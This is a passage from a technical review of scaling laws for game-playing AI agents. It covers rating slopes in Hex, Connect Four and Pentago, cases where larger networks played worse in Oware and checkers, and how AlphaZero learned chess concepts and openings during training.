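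Together the two laws give the best network size for a given compute budget. Both hold for agents on the frontier, so $N^{0.88}$ grows in proportion to $C^{0.55}$, and the best $N$ grows as $C^{0.55/0.88}$, or about $C^{0.62}$. The exponent for Pentago is 0.63. With ten times the compute, the best network is about 4.2 times as large, and the remaining factor of 2.4 goes to longer training. The sizes of the best agents matched this prediction closely, although Neumann and Gros had used those sizes to fit only the prediction's starting point. In a later paper, they describe this as a way to choose a network before training starts.

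A researcher who follows the rule will stop training while the network is still improving, because a larger network would make better use of the remaining compute. Neumann and Gros estimate that the networks in AlphaZero and its Go predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, were up to 100 times too small by the rule. They are cautious about this estimate because those programs played much larger games and used a different kind of network. A smaller network also evaluates positions faster, which helps when each move has a time limit.

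A frontier of the best agents could overstate what a single run will achieve, because it selects the lucky runs. Neumann and Gros therefore averaged the six seeds for each network size and redrew the frontier. The exponents hardly changed, so someone who can do only one run can still use the forecast.

They also checked whether the size law came from agents being rated only against similar agents. They made opponents of varying strength by adding different amounts of randomness to a perfect Connect Four solver's choice of moves. Rating the agents only on games against these opponents gave almost the same exponent. This result is also relevant to strategy, because the agents gained points at almost the same rate against opponents that had not learned by self-play.

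The size law depends on enough training. Early in training, ratings rise in a straight line with the logarithm of network size, but less steeply. A line fitted to undertrained agents will therefore underestimate how much a larger network improves play after full training. In a third game, Oware, the law also failed for the largest networks, which played worse than smaller ones.

### Why Hex has a steeper slope

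In Hex, an agent with twice its opponent's compute should score about 70%, compared with 59% in Connect Four and Pentago. To score 70% in Connect Four, it would need about five times its opponent's compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, suggests comparing such slopes with the 400 points per tenfold increase in compute that independent random draws produce, as in the toy model. The slope for Hex is higher, at 510, and the slopes for Connect Four and Pentago are much lower, at 220.

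Neumann and Gros write that the reason for the difference is unclear. They suggest that it may come from the games or from the networks, since Jones increased both the depth and the width of his networks while they varied only the width. The two studies also measured compute differently, with Neumann and Gros counting only the compute used to generate self-play games. This is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because leaving out a constant share of the total moves the line sideways without changing its slope.

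Tuning may explain more. Jones adapted AlphaZero to small boards and small networks, with larger training batches and a search that relied less on the prior. Neumann and Gros deliberately kept most settings at the defaults of a public software library. If those defaults suited small networks better than large ones, the larger networks would play below their potential and the measured slope would be too shallow. Neumann and Gros warn that better tuning could change their exponents, as it did for the first scaling laws for language models.

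The rating games could also have contributed. Randomness in play brings the ratings of strong and weak players closer together, so Neumann and Gros kept it low by having their agents play at a low temperature, though not at zero. Neither study changed the game, the network and the settings one at a time, so the effect of each is unknown.

All three games produce straight lines, but the slopes differ, so a researcher has to measure the slope for each game and training method with a few small runs. Someone who assumed the Hex slope for Connect Four would overestimate the gain from a tenfold increase in compute by 290 points.

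### Where the line stops

Perfect play limits strength in all three games, and the lines stay straight until they nearly reach that limit. For Connect Four, Neumann and Gros excluded agents within ten points of the perfect solver from the size fit. No complete solver was available for Pentago, so they built a near-perfect opponent by giving their best agent ten times as much search and restricting its first moves to optimal ones from a four-terabyte database. The larger agents' strength levelled off as it approached this opponent's.

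Researchers cannot tell from the early part of the line where it will end. Someone who had trained only small Connect Four agents and had no solver would have extended the line past perfect play and forecast ratings that no player can reach. In chess, nobody knows how much stronger perfect play would be than today's programs. The safest forecasts therefore extend the line only a short way, or cover games with a perfect player to measure against.

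Scores against a weak opponent stop showing progress long before ratings reach a ceiling. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* points out that strength can keep growing without limit, but a win rate can't exceed 100%. Suppose one program is rated 800 points above a human champion and another 1,310 points above. The 510-point gap between the programs is what ten times the compute would give in Hex. In games without draws, the first program would win 99% of its games against the champion and the second 99.95%. The two would seem equally strong to the champion, but the second would win about 95% of its games against the first.

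### Chess and Go

Chess programs differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of size. Monroe and colleagues rated three networks from an earlier project that had learned from a strong chess engine rather than by self-play. The networks evaluate the position after each legal move and play the move they rate highest, without searching further ahead. Those with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters were rated 2,044, 2,257 and 2,299, an average gain of about 170 points for each tenfold increase in size. This is roughly half the gain in Connect Four. With margins of error around 40 points, three ratings are too few to tell whether the gains were already slowing.

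A change in design made a larger difference. Monroe and colleagues compared two networks of almost the same size, trained on games by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. One was an older 195-million-parameter convolutional network, which processes the board much as an image-recognition program processes a picture. The other was their own 191-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with a component that learns how squares relate in chess. Playing directly from the prior, without search, the older network was rated 2,096 and the transformer 2,374. Even with Leela's full search, the transformer added more than 100 points.

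The transformer was also stronger than the 270-million-parameter network from the earlier project, while using less than 2% of its compute per move. A forecast based only on network size would have ranked the two in the wrong order. Later training runs in Braun's much smaller chess project also became stronger partly because of changes to the network's architecture and to how the program generated its training games. A scaling law describes how strength changes with compute for a particular architecture and training method, and a better architecture or method can produce a stronger player with the same compute.

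The same problem arises in Go. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) reports that, without search, the network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, has an Elo rating of about 2,200, and AlphaGo Zero's has a rating of 3,055. The two programs differed in training method as well as network, so the gap of roughly 855 points can't be used to calculate how strength changes with network size.

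### Video games

Jones and the team of Neumann and Gros mostly fitted lines to the results of agents they had already trained. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, four Google DeepMind researchers put more emphasis on testing forecasts. They used two single-player video games: Starpilot, a spaceship shooter, and Craftax, in which the player gathers resources, fights enemies and descends through a dungeon. Both games generate a new layout for each attempt. The agents learned from rewards, without an opponent or a tree search.

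The usual measure of performance in such games is mean return, the average total reward per attempt. The researchers instead rated agents by simulated matches on the same 1,024 layouts, and the agent with the higher return won each match. They set a random player's rating to zero. Ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute.

The researchers fitted these lines to agents trained with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and then extended them by one and two orders of magnitude.

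| Game | Training compute (FLOP) | Forecast rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 |

An error of 80 points, as at 10¹⁹ FLOP, means that an agent with the forecast rating would score about 61% against the real one. That is a good forecast for a hundredfold extrapolation. But both forecasts at 10¹⁹ FLOP were too high, and the last tenfold increase in compute raised ratings by less than the lines implied. For agents with the network size given by the researchers' scaling law, the gain was 210 points instead of 241 in Starpilot, and 123 instead of 224 in Craftax. Gains in Craftax may be starting to slow, although one comparison is too little to be sure.

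Mean return was much harder to forecast. In Starpilot a line fitted the earlier results but extrapolated worse than the rating did, and in Craftax it didn't even fit the earlier results. The researchers explain that rewards don't rise steadily as an agent learns, because one new skill may open up a large source of reward while another that took just as long to learn brings almost nothing. The rating avoids this problem because it depends only on which agent did better on each layout, not by how much. It is easier to forecast partly because it contains less information, and a rating of 2,186 doesn't show how far into the dungeon an agent gets.

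In Craftax, a change of strategy also disrupted a scaling law. The best network size should grow with the compute budget. At 10¹⁴ FLOP a larger network beat a smaller one, but at 3 × 10¹⁴ the smaller one was ahead, and at 10¹⁵ the larger one led again. The researchers examined the agents' behavior at each stage and found that agents with little training improved mainly by getting better at fighting enemies. At 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP the agents had learned to enter the dungeon, whose door on the first level is always open but lies inside a mountain, and they had largely stopped fighting on the way.

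The proposed explanation is that agents at this stage replaced one skill with another rather than adding to it. They could reuse the network capacity they had used for fighting to find their way, so a larger network had no advantage. The smaller network takes less compute to run, so it could practise more with the same total compute. The researchers connect this to ray interference, a known problem in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. The agents' records in fighting and entering the dungeon fit the explanation, but nobody has tested it by changing the rules of Craftax.

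For Craftax, the researchers left out the 10¹⁴ FLOP results when they fitted laws for the training settings, and they fitted the rating line only from 10¹⁵ FLOP upwards. That line alone does not show that the agents switched from fighting to exploring. The researchers conclude that scaling laws may not exist for every game.

In board games too, a measure based on who did better is likely to be smoother than one based on points, and forecasts need testing on larger runs that were not used in the fit. The slopes carry over less well. They are close to the 220 points in Connect Four and Pentago, but this may be a coincidence, since they depend on how much luck each layout involves. The video-game agents also never faced an opponent who could exploit their habits, unlike board-game agents, which face one in every game.

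### Ratings and the moves behind them

These scaling laws predict how well an agent will play, but not what strategy it will use. Jones's formula predicts a rating from compute and board size, and Neumann and Gros's formulas predict playing strength from compute or network size. None of the researchers tried to forecast how often a larger agent would choose a particular opening, or whether it would attack earlier than a smaller one.

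In their one comparison involving moves, Neumann and Gros generated Connect Four positions by random play, used the perfect solver to mark the best moves in each, and measured how well the agents' priors matched them. Larger networks matched the solver slightly better, but the improvement followed no power law, and even the largest remained far from a perfect match. The smallest did worse than if they had given every legal move the same probability. As network size increased, estimates of who would win became slightly more accurate and then less accurate. Over the same range of sizes, the agents' ratings rose in a straight line until they approached perfect play.

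The test was harsh for the agents. Random play leads to positions that rarely come up between competent players, and the solver counted only the fastest win as correct, although a slower win is worth just as much. The priors were also tested without the search that the agents used in rating games. Even so, the rating curve would not have helped predict how closely a larger network would agree with the solver.

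In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a forecast of chess-playing language models' performance with changes in their individual moves. They first trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and finally rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. How well a model predicted human moves after the first stage was a good guide to how many puzzles it would solve after a given amount of training with rewards. They measured puzzles solved on the first attempt rather than a rating, but this relationship serves the same purpose as Jones's law.

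Shen and colleagues had to look at the probabilities of individual moves to find out how the models had improved. On easy puzzles, training with rewards mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had given almost no chance, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. This may explain why the larger models solved more puzzles on the first attempt after this training but hardly any more when allowed 16 attempts.

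## Training experiments where larger networks played worse

A straight-line trend between network size and rating that fits small networks can stop holding well before play is perfect. Neumann and Gros found this in two games in a study of AlphaZero agents published in December 2024 and revised in October 2025. In checkers and in Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell.

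Earlier results had not suggested this. In *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained Oware agents with two hidden layers and found a steady gain of about 180 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. They wrote that this straight-line relation "seems to be universal" for competitive two-player games without hidden information. They warned, however, that it would break down at perfect play, or if nobody adjusted the training settings for large networks. The 2024 study used three hidden layers. Its main aim was to explain why the straight lines appear, and the proposed reason for the fall in strength builds on that explanation.

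### Learning the most common skills first

In English text, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. This is Zipf's law. In general, the frequency of the item at rank $n$ is proportional to $1/n^{\alpha}$, and for words $\alpha$ is close to 1.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used the law to explain why language models improve so regularly with size. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, each either learned or not, and that networks learn the most frequently useful skills first. If the usefulness of skills follows Zipf's law, and each skill reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, a network with the first $n$ skills still pays for all the others:

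$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{n^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha - 1}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain if the network had every skill. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the network size $N$, and

$$L(N) - L_\infty \propto \frac{1}{N^{\alpha-1}}$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$, a network ten times as large would have about a third of the excess loss.

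Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 small artificial tasks whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. In each task, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits in a string was odd or even. The networks learned each task suddenly, after a long period without progress, but they learned different tasks at different times, so the overall loss fell smoothly. Sudden discoveries may underlie Jones's smooth compute frontier in Hex in the same way. In real language models, the loss on most words falls in several stages instead of one, which Michaud and colleagues would explain by several skills contributing to the same prediction.

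If the model held for board games, it would help forecast skills as well as ratings. Someone who knew how often each skill was useful could work out which skills a larger network would add.

### Why positions in games follow Zipf's law

Nobody has a list of the skills in a board game, so Neumann and Gros used positions as a substitute and counted how often each one came up in self-play. In Connect Four and Pentago, the counts followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.8 to 1.0. Other researchers had found the same pattern in the openings of human chess and Go players. AlphaZero trains without human games, so human preferences can't fully explain the pattern.

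The branching of games provides a simpler explanation. Suppose players choose at random among seven moves on every turn, and each position can arise in only one way. After one move there are seven possible positions, each occurring in 1/7 of games. After two moves there are 49, each occurring in 1/49 of games, and they take ranks 8 to 56. After three there are 343, which take ranks 57 to 399. At any depth, a position's rank multiplied by the share of games that contain it is between 1/7 and 7/6. Frequency therefore falls roughly as one over rank, which is Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, though the curve falls in steps. When Neumann and Gros had random players follow the real rules of Connect Four and Pentago, the steps largely blended into a line. The preferences of trained agents smoothed it further.

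The exponent hardly varied between agents. Among networks of different sizes, its standard deviation was 0.02 in Oware and 0.01 or less in the other three games, so a forecaster could predict a larger network's exponent quite precisely. However, the curve shows how often the most common position occurs, not which position it is, so two programs that favour different openings can have the same curve.

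### Changing the temperature

Neumann and Gros altered how often positions occurred in Connect Four by changing the temperature at which trained agents chose their moves, whereas researchers can't alter how often words occur in a language. At low temperatures the agents repeated a few popular games, and the frequencies of the remaining positions fell more steeply with rank. Strength also grew more steeply with network size, so both power-law exponents were larger.

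A high temperature makes agents play worse moves, which might have explained the result. Neumann and Gros checked this with a perfect solver and found that the probability of an optimal move stayed constant up to a temperature of about 0.5. All the measurements they relied on were taken below that temperature, so they concluded that the change in position frequencies had caused the change in the scaling law.

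The experiment changed only the games that agents played after training. It shows that the slope depends on which positions come up in rating games, but it doesn't test whether Zipf's law in the training data made the networks improve as they did. The relationship between the two exponents was also curved, whereas the model of Michaud and colleagues predicts a straight line. At temperatures below 0.05, the repeated games accounted for 75–90% of all positions, so the exponent described only the rest.

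A worse problem is that the formula itself makes the scaling exponent equal to $\alpha - 1$, which is zero or negative for the values of $\alpha$ that Neumann and Gros measured in training games. Taken literally, the formula implies that larger networks would not improve at all. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) raises the same problem for the model in general, which predicts no benefit from size at $\alpha = 1$, contrary to what researchers observe. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that they lack a full theory connecting position frequencies to ratings, and that a network's loss is only indirectly related to how often it wins. Nobody can yet calculate the slope of a rating curve from a game's structure.

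### Common positions are the hardest

The evidence is stronger for the idea that networks learn positions in order of frequency. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros compared the networks' estimates of who would win with the solver's answers. The estimates were most accurate for the most common positions and less accurate for rarer ones. Common positions come early in the game, with the most play still ahead, so they are the hardest to calculate. When positions were ranked from most to least common, the time the solver needed fell exponentially with rank, so the networks were most accurate on the positions that took the solver longest.

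Larger networks also gave more accurate estimates. This trend was much clearer than in the earlier test on randomly generated positions, presumably because a network's capacity is used for the positions it encounters.

However, accuracy declined gradually with rank, while the model predicts a sharp boundary between learned and unlearned skills. Neumann and Gros attribute this to the fact that positions are not independent skills, as what a network learns in one often helps in another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the original model treats skills as separate contributions and mostly ignores how they build on one another.

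### Oware and checkers

An Oware board has two rows of six houses, with four seeds in each house at the start. A player picks up all the seeds in one house and drops them one by one in the houses that follow. If the last seed brings an opponent's house to two or three seeds, the player captures those seeds. Whoever captures 25 of the 48 seeds wins.

Neumann and Gros trained the Oware and checkers agents with the settings that had produced straight lines in Connect Four and Pentago. Ratings rose with network size and then abruptly fell. Oware agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings, so at least in Oware, the original agents had not reached perfect play.

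In Connect Four and Pentago, players only add pieces, and the number of possible positions is still large when the game ends. Captures in Oware and checkers remove pieces, so the number of possible positions first grows and then shrinks. Two opposing kings can stand on a checkers board in only 992 ways. Three seeds can lie in Oware's twelve houses in only 364 ways, although Neumann and Gros give 1,728, which treats the seeds as distinguishable. Many games pass through this small set of endgame positions, so some of them occur about as often as opening positions.

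In Oware, the hundred most common positions all come from openings. From about rank 164, late positions suddenly make up more than 80% of the total. In checkers, the change is gradual. About half of checkers games end in a draw after 40 turns without a capture, so each of these draws can add many nearly empty boards to the count.

### How endings could crowd out openings

In Oware, the error in all but the largest networks' estimates jumped by up to a factor of ten at the rank where endgame positions start to predominate. Neumann and Gros then separated early positions from late ones and found that larger networks were more accurate on the late positions but less accurate on the early ones. Larger networks still had lower loss averaged over all positions, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have thought they played better.

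The network's accuracy matters more for winning in the opening than near the end of the game. When only a few moves remain, the tree search can often reach the end and find the best move even if the network's estimates are poor. In the opening, 300 passes of the search don't come close to the end, so the agent has to rely on the network.

The largest Oware network's error on early positions fell at first, then stopped falling, and rose towards the end of training. Its error on late positions fell throughout.

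Neumann and Gros hypothesize that every network starts by learning the most common positions, which are openings. A small network has room for little else, while a large one goes on to learn many endings. As the agents improve, the correct estimates for openings change, because the result depends on how well both sides play the rest of the game. Estimates for endings hardly change, because the outcome is already decided. Changing targets can also leave some neurons dormant, as Sokar and colleagues showed in 2023, which reduces what a network can learn.

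After such a change, almost everything the small network has learned is wrong, so further training corrects it. Most of what the large network has learned is still right. It would have to get worse at some endings to relearn the openings, and training may get stuck before that happens.

This last step is the least convincing, because it counts positions without weighting them by how often they occur. If frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of exactly 1, the 150 most common positions would account for about 57% of all appearances of the top 10,000. Errors in the openings would then still contribute heavily to the average loss, so training should correct them. Oware's surplus of common endings lowers that share, but openings would have to become quite rare before training could leave those errors uncorrected.

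Removing late positions from the training data did not stop larger networks from playing worse. Neumann and Gros suggest that the skills the large networks overlearn only partly coincide with late positions. That may be right, but removal would also fail if endings were not the cause. The test is also hard to interpret because a network without practice in endings would misjudge them when its search reached them, which could lower its rating.

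Positions are a rough substitute for skills in other ways. Neumann and Gros left out positions that occurred only once, although these make up most of the data. When they grouped positions by the difference between the two players' captures, leaving out the rare positions changed the distribution considerably. In checkers, endings start to dominate only at very high ranks, and locating that point would take an enormous number of games. The evidence that large networks sacrificed openings for endings therefore comes from Oware alone.

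### Other explanations

No other group appears to have repeated the Oware and checkers experiments. The simplest alternative explanation is that the training settings did not suit large networks, as the 2022 paper had warned. Different settings did produce stronger Oware agents. It would still need to be explained why the same settings worked for large networks in Connect Four and Pentago. One possible reason is that the games differ in length, and the 2022 study had already changed one setting for Oware because of this.

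Large networks have also deteriorated in other kinds of reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large, fully connected networks accumulated dormant neurons late in training. Resets restored the networks' progress, and large networks with many connections removed avoided the problem. Both remedies would be worth trying in Oware. If they restored accuracy in the opening, dormant neurons would be a much more credible cause of the lost accuracy.

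*Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the worse performance of larger networks to their design. In agents that learn from images, enlarging only the layer that receives the processed image hurt performance about as much as enlarging the whole network. The Oware agents have no image-processing stage, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to them.

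The variety of the training data may also matter. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025) found much less dormancy in large networks that trained on many tasks, and disputes the view that size itself is harmful. This is consistent with larger networks playing worse in some games and not in others. *Can Scale Save Us from Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that larger language models kept their ability to learn for longer than small ones, whereas in Oware the large networks failed to recover. This result is harder to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. Neumann and Gros could reply that in their account networks of both sizes lose capacity, and the large ones fail only because they get stuck.

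Forgetting also occurs in self-play at a single network size. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026) trained an agent on a Nordic game in which one side defends a king and the other attacks. As in Oware, the agent's overall rating rose steadily even though it got worse at one part of the game. Late in training, its win rate as defender fell to 52% while its win rate as attacker climbed to 86%. Training became more stable when the researchers stored more past games to learn from and added rotated copies of positions. In chess, Braun enlarged a trained network, which regained the smaller network's strength but didn't surpass it in the limited training available. This plateau is only weak evidence that chess has the same problem.

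### Looking for a warning

A researcher who had trained only small Oware networks would have seen ratings rise in a straight line with network size and predicted that they would keep rising. Nothing in those results indicated that ratings would fall, or that larger networks would become better at endings and worse at openings.

Researchers could have anticipated the problem from the shape of the game tree. Counting the positions in games played by small agents takes little compute and shows that endings are unusually common. The rules alone are a less reliable guide. If three seeds remain in an unfinished game of Oware, each player must have captured between 21 and 24, so nearly empty boards arise only in close games. Random players might reach them less often than trained agents do.

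The warning would have been vague, though. Neumann and Gros found the connection after seeing the results, and it rests on only two games that converge and two that don't. It also can't be used to predict the network size at which play should start to get worse, because nobody knows how many parameters a position takes up. By the same reasoning, chess and Go should not have the problem, since Go ends with a crowded board and checkmate can come with many pieces left, but nobody has tested this. A more direct test would be to change Oware so that the first player to capture 13 seeds wins, which would keep at least 24 seeds on the board until the final capture. If larger networks no longer played worse under this rule, the endings would be the likely cause of the original decline.

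Measuring accuracy separately in openings and endings might have given a better warning. Neumann and Gros report that estimates of early positions got progressively worse as networks grew, so the trend may have been visible while ratings were still rising. If so, ratings rose for a while despite the less accurate openings, and a forecaster would also have needed to know how much accuracy the agents could lose before they started to lose games.

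## How openings and skills change during training

The largest Oware network got better at judging openings and then got worse, so its early checkpoints would have predicted its later play poorly. Chess and Go offer a fairer test of whether later play can be forecast, because AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero kept getting stronger as they trained. If their openings and skills had changed as steadily as their ratings, a researcher could have forecast their later play by extending the trend across checkpoints.

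### Looking for chess concepts inside the network

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess for a million steps, compared with the original 700,000, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Each step updated the network's parameters using 4,096 positions from recent self-play games. The researchers examined what the network had learned at different stages, which opening moves it favored, and how checkpoints performed against each other.

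To find out what it knew, they needed concepts that a computer could calculate for any position. They took 93 from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, including scores for material, mobility and king safety. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once. Then they ran 100,000 positions from human games through the network and fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to estimate each concept from the activity in a single layer:

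$$\hat{c} = w \cdot z + b$$

Here $z$ is the list of 16,384 numbers that the layer produces for a position, and $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights and constant. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe can only succeed if a small part of the layer's activity already reflects the concept. On 30,000 new positions, the researchers scored each probe by

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat{c})^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

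where $c$ is the true value and $\bar{c}$ its average. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect estimates give 1. Concepts with a yes-or-no answer have a similar scale, on which coin-tossing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8. The test positions were the same at every checkpoint, so a higher score had to come from a change in the network, whatever games it was playing by then.

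Early in training, the probes could hardly estimate Stockfish's overall score for a position. They began to improve after 16,000 steps, exceeded an $r^2$ of 0.75 by 64,000, and levelled off at about 128,000. The probes' accuracy on many other concepts started to climb at around 32,000 steps. A second training run followed a very similar course.

A high score doesn't prove that the network uses a concept to choose its moves, since the probe may pick up something that often occurs with it. The method also finds only concepts that somebody thought to include. When McGrath and colleagues divided each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns without reference to human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. A forecaster who tracked only predefined concepts might miss a new skill.

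### Material first, king safety later

The researchers also tested how closely the network's value estimates followed the concepts. They fitted

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

at successive checkpoints, where $c$ is now a list of concept scores and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. A larger weight means that the value depends more closely on that concept.

Material began to matter at 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000. Space, which measures how many safe squares a player's pieces have near the centre, became relevant late and was never very important. In a separate fit that used only the number of each type of piece, the weights after 128,000 steps approached the values that chess players generally accept. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network did most of its learning about material between 10,000 and 30,000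 steps and refined the result afterwards.

Someone who had taught chess to children could have guessed some of this order, because beginners also learn early what the pieces are worth. They could also have forecast the final piece values from a textbook. An earlier checkpoint would have been less useful, because at 10,000 steps the network's evaluations of positions gave little sign that king safety would matter later.

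### A burst of openings

For the first 25,000 steps, the network's prior spread its probability almost evenly over White's 20 first moves. It then adopted the two most popular human first moves, advancing the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares (1.e4 and 1.d4), within about 30,000 steps. The rise of 1.e4 took around 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training run. Over roughly the same period, the network learned to answer 1.e4. The combined probability of the four replies e5, c5, e6 and c6 started at 20%, as expected from an even spread over Black's 20 possible replies, and reached 80% by 60,000 steps. After that, the network refined its openings gradually over hundreds of thousands of steps.

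A forecaster who extended the trend from the first 25,000 steps would have predicted little change. McGrath and colleagues suggest that openings started to develop once the network had learned enough about the value of pieces for a good opening to bring a tangible advantage. Before that, later blunders presumably wiped out any advantage gained in the opening. The training loop may also have accelerated the change by reinforcing moves whose prior probability had begun to rise.

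The random games that filled the training data at the start did not cause the delay. They supplied a million positions, which the network used up within 250 steps, and by step 25,000 newer versions of the network had taken over self-play 25 times. McGrath and colleagues expect that replacing the self-play network more or less often would change when the burst begins, so its timing here may not apply to a differently configured program. A researcher who saw the network learning about material could have taken this as a sign that openings would soon follow, but could not have told from it which ones.

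Even during the burst, extending the current trend could give a wrong prediction. After 1.e4 e5, the network quickly learned to favour both 2.Nf3, which attacks Black's pawn with a knight, and 2.d4, which challenges it with another pawn. It then dropped 2.d4 almost as quickly as it had adopted it, and 2.Nf3 became the standard move. Someone who extended the two rising curves would have expected White to keep playing both. A chess player might have made a better prediction, because 2.d4 has the well-known drawback that after Black takes the pawn and White's queen recaptures, Black can develop a knight and attack the queen at the same time.

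The program settled on most of the familiar openings long before it reached full strength. The network had chosen its main replies to 1.e4 by 60,000 steps, whereas in a separate run with similar settings, Silver and colleagues' AlphaZero overtook Stockfish only after 300,000 steps. Much of the later improvement therefore came with little change in which openings the network played, although it may still have changed how it played the positions that followed.

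None of these researchers tested how well one checkpoint forecasts the next. In a simple test, a forecaster would see every checkpoint up to, say, 50,000 steps and assign probabilities to the opening moves at 100,000. The test could use log loss to compare a forecast that assumes no change, one that extends the recent trend and one that uses the frequencies in human games. The case of 2.d4 suggests that extending the trend would sometimes do worse than assuming no change.

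### Human openings as a forecast

Human chess openings became more varied over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero's became less varied during training. McGrath and colleagues calculated the entropy of White's first move in a large database of human games. In the 135 recorded games from 1400 to 1800, it was 0.33 bits, equivalent to 1.3 equally likely moves, because nearly everyone began with 1.e4. The queen's pawn opening became more common in the early twentieth century, and players later adopted more flexible first moves such as 1.c4 and 1.Nf3. By the end of that century, the entropy in top-level games had reached 1.87 bits, or 3.7 equally likely moves. AlphaZero's entropy fell from 4.32 bits to about 3 bits or slightly less.

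The contrast is less surprising given where the two figures started. An untrained network's entropy starts at the maximum and can't rise, while the human figure started close to zero and had little room to fall. They also measure different things, since the network's figure is the spread of a single prior, including the effects of deliberate noise in self-play, and the human figure is the spread of choices among many players. Still, human history would have been a poor guide to the order in which AlphaZero explored its openings. People spent centuries on one first move before seriously trying others, while AlphaZero considered all of them from the start and discarded most.

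Human games were a better guide to which openings AlphaZero would play. Silver and colleagues listed the 12 openings that occurred more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. AlphaZero had seen none of those games, but it discovered all 12 and played each frequently at some point in its training. DeepMind (2018) reports that it also arrived at familiar ideas about king safety and pawn structure.

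However, the list includes only openings that are popular with people, so it can't reveal openings that AlphaZero played often and people had neglected. The frequencies are also a poor measure of how well AlphaZero played each opening. It beat Stockfish in 100-game matches starting from each of the 12, regardless of how often it had chosen that opening in self-play.

The same approach was less successful in shogi, or Japanese chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, tracked how often AlphaZero played the two most common human openings as it trained. It often played one but rarely the other, departing from it on the first move, so a forecast based on human games would have been right about only one of them. AlphaZero's rating did not indicate this preference. It overtook Elmo, the champion shogi program,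 after 110,000 training steps, sooner than it overtook Stockfish in chess.

### What Kramnik saw in the games

Opening frequencies are a poor guide to how a program plays after the opening. To study later play, McGrath and colleagues had checkpoints play each other and gave a random sample of 100 games from each of three pairings to Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the paper. He described the differences in play before seeing the probe results or other measurements.

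| Checkpoints (training steps) | Kramnik's description of the difference |
|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | The earlier version judged material crudely in complex positions and lost pieces in bad exchanges. The later one had a solid grasp of material and took advantage. |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | The later version understood king safety better. The earlier one underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. |
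| 64,000 and 128,000 | The later version judged more accurately which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended well and won with the extra material. |

His account agrees well with the fitted weights, in which material mattered from 16,000 steps and king safety from 32,000. The agreement is somewhat informative because he formed his opinion without the numbers, but the researchers did not compare his descriptions with those of other grandmasters.

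Kramnik described changes that had already happened, which is easier than forecasting them. The 64,000-step version beat its predecessor partly through attacks and sacrifices that the predecessor underestimated. In the next set of games, Kramnik was most struck by how well the 128,000-step version defended against such sacrifices. A reader who knew only the earlier games might instead have expected it to attack even more boldly. Kramnik did not count how often each version attacked, so attacks may also have become more common.

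### Tactical and positional openings

Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play, which relies on small, long-lasting advantages. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this is because the almost flat prior early in training spreads the search over many moves, so it can't look far ahead. A tactic may pay off within a few moves, but a positional advantage can take much longer to have an effect. With 20 equally likely moves per turn, there are 400 positions two plies ahead, and an 800-pass search gets little further. If the prior narrows the choice to four moves per turn, there are 256 positions four plies ahead, so the same search can go about twice as deep.

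To test this, Kramnik chose ten sharp, tactical opening lines, including the Najdorf Sicilian and the King's Indian, and ten quieter lines, including the Berlin defence and the Queen's Gambit Declined. All gave White and Black equal chances. Successive checkpoints played 100 games from each line at about one second per move, for a total of 1,000 games per row of the table.

| Checkpoints (training steps) | Openings | Later version won | Drawn | Later version lost | Estimated rating gap |
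|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 and 64,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
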